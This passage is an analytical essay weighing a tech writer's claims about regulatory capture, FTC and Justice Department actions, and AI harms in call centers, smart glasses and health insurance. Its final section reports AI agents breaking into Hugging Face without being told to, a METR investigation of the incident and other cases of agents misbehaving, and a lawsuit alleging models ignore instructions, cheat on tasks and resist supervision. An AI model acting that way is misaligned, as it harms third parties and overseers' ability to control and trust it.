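Bode had little evidence of why the department had agreed to the settlement when he first wrote about it, but the Wall Street Journal provided some in August. The Journal's reporter explained in PBS News' *How Trump intervened in the DOJ case against Live Nation* that Trump had urged senior officials to settle only days before the trial. Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, had met Trump in the Oval Office on February 27. Techdirt's *More Details Emerge On How Trump Cronyism Ruined The Attempt To Break* says that Rapino asked for a favour and got it in exchange for help with bookings at the Kennedy Center, the Washington arts venue that Trump then controlled. The Journal passage it quotes doesn't quite establish that exchange. According to that passage, Trump called the meeting to discuss bookings and also asked why the company hadn't reached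 a deal.

A president pushing prosecutors to settle just before a trial is strong evidence of political interference. Roger Alford, a Republican who used to work in the Justice Department's antitrust division, called it "selective non-prosecution of political allies", according to *Ex-DoJ Antitrust Attorneys Slam Live Nation-Ticketmaster Settlement*.

The FTC didn't follow the department's lead. It was still pursuing its own case against Live Nation, according to the Daily Signal's *State AGs Are Right*, a conservative criticism of the deal. In an April Techdirt post about hidden fees, Bode mistakenly wrote that the FTC was the agency that had settled. States don't always hold out for more, either. In September 2026, twelve of them settled a challenge to the Paramount–Warner Bros. merger for far less than they had demanded ten weeks earlier, according to a commentary in MLex (2026).

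### The fines on AT&T and Verizon

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the FCC could fine AT&T $57 million and Verizon $48 million for selling access to customers' location data. The New York Times had revealed in 2018 that stalkers and people posing as police could buy such data.

The companies relied on a 2024 decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in which the court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had violated the right to a jury trial by imposing fines through its own system. An appeals court had accepted this argument in AT&T's case. But under the FCC's process, a company that refuses to pay can make the government sue for the money in front of a jury. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge similarly said the carriers "were always free to challenge" the penalties in court.

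Bode welcomed the ruling but found it surprising. He said the justices had to choose between protecting corporations and preserving Trump's ability to use agencies as weapons, and that they chose to help Trump. No outcome could have counted against this explanation, because a decision against the FCC would have shown the court serving corporate power instead. The explanation also fits the vote badly, since only Clarence Thomas dissented and the majority included all three justices appointed by Democrats, who had no obvious wish to help Carr.

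Bode also gets part of the history wrong. He says the fines would never have come without the Biden FCC, but the agency first proposed them in 2020, under Trump's first chairman, Ajit Pai. Biden's FCC made them final in 2024. And since AT&T had won in the appeals court, it was Trump's government that asked the Supreme Court to reverse that loss. If the big carriers controlled the FCC, the easiest favour would have been not to appeal. (Bode could reasonably reply that the administration wanted the power for other purposes, and he doubts that Carr will hurry to collect the money.)

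### The FTC and AI companies

Few of Bode's posts about the FTC concern AI. His closest example of selective federal action on AI involves the Justice Department and Musk. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued Musk's xAI over gas turbines that power its data center near Memphis, saying the company had installed them without the required permits. In June 2026 the department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI work that supports the military. Bode says Musk got this help from a presidency he "helped purchase". The department did intervene on xAI's side, but Bode is inferring the motive. His inference would have more support if the department refused to do the same for another AI company with military customers.

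The FTC has been cautious about regulating AI. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. The agency cited Trump's plan to remove obstacles to AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*. Ferguson says the FTC will use its existing powers against deception and won't become a general AI regulator unless Congress tells it to. In September 2025 the FTC did order seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots. The seven included xAI, which is some evidence against favouritism, although the FTC ordered the study under a power that doesn't require a specific law enforcement purpose.

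The main test so far is an FTC investigation into possible consumer protection violations. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

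If this is real enforcement, the FTC should eventually identify a false claim or a harm to users and seek a remedy that a court can review. It should also hold xAI and Meta to the same standard. An investigation that drags on without charges would suggest selective pressure, as would one that ends after a company changes its chatbot's political answers or gives the White House something unrelated to consumers.

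There are reasons to suspect pressure. The administration had already fought with Anthropic because the company wouldn't let officials use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, according to another Techdirt post. Ferguson is leading the investigation while also serving as a vice chair of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates the federal response to AI risks. In July the FTC also proposed a policy on the accuracy of AI answers, which Masnick believes the agency will use to punish "woke" ones. Anthropic has said that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

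On the other hand, safety incidents and privacy are ordinary subjects for a consumer protection agency, unlike Media Matters' journalism. The investigation also covers OpenAI, so a grudge against Anthropic can't fully explain it. So far it looks more like enforcement than the FTC's speech cases do, but subpoenas are only the start, and a politically motivated investigation could begin with the same requests as a real one.

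### When companies ask for rules

Bode mostly worries about companies that want less regulation, but some large ones seek rules that would burden their rivals. Masnick thinks Meta did this in August 2026, when it settled child-safety claims by 52 state and local attorneys general. The company agreed to pay up to about $16.7 billion and change its platforms, including by checking users' ages. Masnick argues that Meta has long wanted child-safety rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow, and that the settlement will help it set the standard for everyone else.

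The theory is plausible, but the price of the settlement counts against it. Bad headlines and a run of unfavourable rulings are enough to explain why Meta would settle. The agreement also makes Meta pay more if YouTube and TikTok adopt the same features, which Masnick calls bizarre. That would be a strange term for Meta to accept if its main aim was to burden its rivals.

Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking both kinds of advantage. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than Congress's main bill. It would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic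 said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter legislation. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

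Sacks has a point, because compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and a leading company has something to gain if everyone slows down. But the waiting period would also restrict Anthropic, and a startup that isn't building frontier models might hardly be affected by the law. Whether the law favors large companies would depend on its details, especially which companies it covers and who sets the tests. A company's support for a rule isn't enough to show capture, since the company may support it on its merits. Sacks's charge also suits investors who would prefer no rule.

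Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research.

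In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues listed 27 patterns of capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles. They most often found attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing law, such as contentious readings of privacy or copyright rules. A common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Neither study measures how often capture succeeds. The interviews record what experts believe, and the news sample depends on what journalists chose to cover.

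Bode's account of AI fits the experts' main worry, that companies will get weak rules or none. It is much less useful for explaining why companies ask for regulation, although he described something similar in telecom, where providers backed state laws against municipal networks. In the FTC's speech cases and Carr's threats, politicians are using an agency to control companies and critics, which is not regulatory capture in the usual sense. The remedy would have to limit both the president's and the industry's power over the agency.

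## Whether AI harms come from corporate power or from the technology

Bode thinks much of the harm people blame on AI starts with the companies that use it. He makes this claim most directly in his March 2026 post on telecom call centers. He argues that when unethical executives add AI to an industry that monopoly has already damaged, they automate its failings. He thinks the market has to be repaired first, because "if you don't fix the underlying monopolization, you can't fix the symptoms".

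Bode concedes that AI might improve some parts of customer service, and in another post that month he wrote that it "may have utility for many".

Bode attributes the harms to both monopoly and unaccountable executives. The two usually go together in telecom, but a company with many rivals can still treat people badly. So it's worth asking whether the harm in each of his examples would remain if customers could easily leave, or if a strong regulator were watching.

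### Call centers

In March 2026 Carr circulated a plan to restrict American telecom companies' use of foreign call centers. Bode suspects it is patriotic cover for a coming wave of layoffs. He expects some to come from AI but "a huge amount" from mergers that Carr approved. It is reasonable to expect layoffs from mergers, since a merged company doesn't need two support departments. But Bode gives no figures for the split between AI and mergers, and the layoffs hadn't happened when he wrote.

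Worldwide data suggest a larger role for AI. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by a workforce data company, put call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after 62 quarterly readings without such a decline. In middle-income countries, call center jobs had tracked other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Then they stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing, so a general slump can't explain this.

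Mergers between American phone companies can't explain the global decline in call center jobs that Revelio reports. But Revelio's figures don't measure how much of that decline AI caused, and little can be learned from them about American telecom, because they cover call centers that serve all kinds of businesses. Offshoring doesn't show up in the global total either. When a company moves a job from Ohio to Manila, the total stays the same even though an American has lost work.

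AI may even encourage offshoring. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still growing in November 2026. But Goldman Sachs found that job growth since late 2022 had slowed more in industries more exposed to AI, according to Newsway (2026), most clearly in rich countries such as Germany, Australia and the United States. Testing Bode's prediction would require comparing call center jobs at providers that merged with jobs at similar providers that used much the same AI but didn't merge.

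Many of the layoffs would probably happen in a competitive market too. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with an AI one. A provider with rivals would want that saving at least as much as a monopoly would. Competition matters more for service quality, because a company whose customers can leave has to consider what they prefer. The essay notes that customers strongly prefer dealing with people, and that a few companies rehired call center staff soon after dismissing them. Bode's theory therefore explains bad automated service better than it explains lost jobs.

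### Meta's smart glasses

In July 2026 Bode wrote about Conversation Focus, a feature of Meta's smart glasses that amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to. Meta had limited it to three hours a month for anyone without a $19.99 subscription. The feature runs on chips inside the glasses, and it kept working when a reporter at The Verge turned off the internet connection, so the limit doesn't save Meta any server costs. Meta replied that most people wouldn't reach the limit and that the subscription had other benefits, such as premium support. Bode compares the limit to Comcast's caps on broadband use, which he says had no engineering purpose either.

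AI is hardly to blame for this, since a company could do the same with any product whose software it controls. Bode mentions BMW's attempt to charge a subscription for heated seats. But BMW has plenty of competitors, and Bode ranks Meta fourth in AI at best. He jokes that he learned from years of covering telecom that a company is supposed to destroy its competitors before it adds surcharges, and that tech companies are "skipping some steps". If they can skip those steps, this kind of harm doesn't require a monopoly.

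Competition would still help people who haven't bought the glasses yet, because a rival could advertise a pair without limits. It would do less for existing owners, because they have already paid for the hardware. A regulator could protect them by making companies honor what they advertised at the time of sale, assuming Meta had advertised the feature without a limit.

The same post mentions a more serious problem, which is men using the glasses to film women without their consent. The technology matters much more here, because a camera built into a pair of glasses makes covert filming easier whoever sells it. A more competitive market would probably lead more people to wear such glasses.

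### Health insurance

Bode's best evidence comes from health insurance. Techdirt's *‘AI’ Is Supercharging Our Broken Healthcare System’s Worst Tendencies* draws on an investigation by the medical news site STAT into UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer. The company's nH Predict tool used records from six million patients to estimate how long elderly patients would need care such as rehab. UnitedHealth called the estimate a guide, but STAT reported that managers told staff to follow it precisely so that the company could stop paying on the predicted date. The tool reportedly did not account for some important facts, such as whether a patient had caught pneumonia during the stay. Some patients who won an appeal received another denial within days.

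(Bode presents this as a story about language models, but nothing in the description of nH Predict suggests that it is one.)

Bode also writes that human reviewers reversed the AI's decisions about 90 percent of the time. The lawsuit he cites alleged only that more than 90 percent of denials were overturned when patients appealed. Only 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would recheck the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far below 90 percent. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, denies that anyone used the tool to make coverage decisions.

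Bode's claim that the system was already broken is better supported. Many insurers require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers* reported that a federal investigation published in 2022 examined prior authorization denials in private Medicare plans and found that the plans should have granted 13 percent of those requests. An AI system trained on such decisions could learn the same mistakes. KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* quotes a warning that AI might "replicate a bad human system".

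More competition might not fix this. Medicare pays a private plan a set amount for each member, so the plan gains when it spends less on care. People often choose a plan while they are healthy, and can't easily find out how likely it is to cut off rehab. A plan with many rivals could even use the money it saves through denials to offer lower premiums.

Regulation looks more promising. Nover reports in *Get AI out of my health care* that in February 2024 the government told Medicare insurers an algorithm could help with a coverage decision but couldn't deny a claim by itself. That rule is hard to enforce if an employee approves whatever the software suggests. *AI-Generated Denials*, a Columbia Law Review note, argues that the government should make insurers disclose more and make appeals easier. It opens with Carol Clemens, who entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse.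 Ten days later, her insurer refused to keep paying for it.

The government's use of AI is a useful test because it removes the private insurer. On January 1, 2026, Medicare began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states, covering up to 6.5 million patients in its traditional program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026). Companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve 13 kinds of service, including epidural injections for pain. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes the problems that followed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the program's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. EFF says they show widespread delays and denials of care, along with reports of harm to patients.

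So these problems don't require a dominant insurer, though they may still require bad incentives. The USC Schaeffer Center explains that the government pays the contractors a percentage of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments they deny. Many of the same companies do this work for private Medicare plans. Medicare checks for inappropriate denials, but a contractor still earns more when it denies more treatments. This supports Bode's points about incentives and weak oversight, and counts against treating monopoly as the root of the problem.

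AI also makes some of the harm worse. When an employee has to review every case, staff time limits how many denials an insurer can issue. Software removes much of that limit, and a predicted discharge date gives managers a number to enforce.

### AI Now and Masnick

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar argument about the companies that build AI. *Artificial Power* (2025), its report, says that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in big tech companies. Around 2012 it became clear that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The largest companies had the most of both, so they hired the leading researchers and steered the field toward ever larger models.

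On this view, the companies' interests shaped what kind of AI exists, so the technology isn't a neutral tool that fell into the wrong hands. Repairing the telecom market wouldn't solve that problem, and AI Now wants people to reject the industry's whole direction. AI Now means its argument to hold "whether or not the technology even works well", which seems like a weakness, because how much concentration people should tolerate depends partly on what they get in return.

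Masnick is much keener on AI tools than Bode is. In a 2026 Techdirt post, he describes having an AI agent build a video conferencing platform one Saturday while he put up a fence, which he says took longer. He hopes such tools will free people from the big platforms, but only if they are combined with open standards that no company controls. He also thinks AI is valuable when people choose to use it, and that people who are forced to use it won't learn to use it well.

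That is a good rule for offices, but it doesn't help the patients in Bode's example, because UnitedHealth used nH Predict willingly and the patients never used it. AI Now's complaint that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us" fits their situation better.

Masnick also says that most companies that blame large layoffs on AI had hired too many people and want a better story for Wall Street. This may be true of many software companies, but it fits call centers less well. A correction of old hiring mistakes should fade with time, and Revelio found that the most recent quarter had the steepest drop yet.

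### Whether the products work and pay

Bode often calls AI products "under-cooked", and in July 2026 he suggested that AI might never be profitable. He can point to real failures. In early 2026, an Ars Technica reporter lost his job after publishing quotes that ChatGPT had invented. Bode blamed the reporter for not checking them, but also media owners for pushing AI into overworked newsrooms to cut costs.

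"Under-cooked" is out of date as a general description of AI in late 2026. Masnick was holding staff meetings on software an agent had written for him. Revelio reports that TP, a global call center operator, is aiming to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. It also reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, thinks AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50 percent. Both companies have reasons to impress investors, but eight quarters of falling employment suggest that some of the savings are real.

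Better AI creates a problem for Bode's theory because he predicts a "badly automated" industry. If a cable monopoly's AI agent answers immediately and fixes the fault, customers will still pay monopoly prices, as Bode predicts, but they will get better service than he predicts.

Profitability is a separate question, since a product can save its users money while its developer loses billions. In 2025 AI Now wrote that AI had no profitable uses and that none were "even on the horizon", and pointed to a $5 billion loss at OpenAI. The call center savings are evidence against the claim about uses, but they don't show whether developers will earn back what they have spent on data centers. Bode treats rising AI prices as a sign of desperation, but prices could also be rising because customers find the products worth more than they used to pay.

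### Harms that nobody chose

In all of these cases, someone chose to use AI in a way that hurt other people. Bode's theory is less able to explain harms that come from how a capable system behaves, whoever owns it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without OpenAI telling them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

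It's hard to see what OpenAI gained from this. A smaller company with the same agents would have faced the same danger, and splitting OpenAI into several competitors could have created more places for it to happen. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI developers.

The obvious reply is that companies decide how much risk to take. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta also wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details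 of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That does little to show whether the harm comes from the technology or from corporate power, since the major labs are also racing one another and may all be under pressure to cut corners. A fair comparison would need equally capable systems from a developer without that pressure, but the leading systems all come from companies in the race.

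Bonta's complaint relies on both explanations. It says OpenAI's models ignore instructions and cheat on tasks, and it cites the company's finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that finding is right, the technology creates the danger, and making models safe will take more time and money as they improve. Commercial pressure makes a company less willing to spend either.

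Strong oversight would help under both explanations, which supports Bode's case for it. His other remedy, more competition, could make things worse if the race between companies is part of the problem. State oversight has also drawn criticism. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit an earlier deal with OpenAI. The coalition said the deal had let the company complete its for-profit restructuring without properly protecting its nonprofit mission.

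Bode doesn't appear to have written about the Hugging Face break-in or the wider risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. The closest he comes is a line in the Ars Technica post about a coder who "had his AI agent create an entire smear campaign" against a volunteer who had rejected AI-written code, but Bode describes the agent as doing what the coder wanted.
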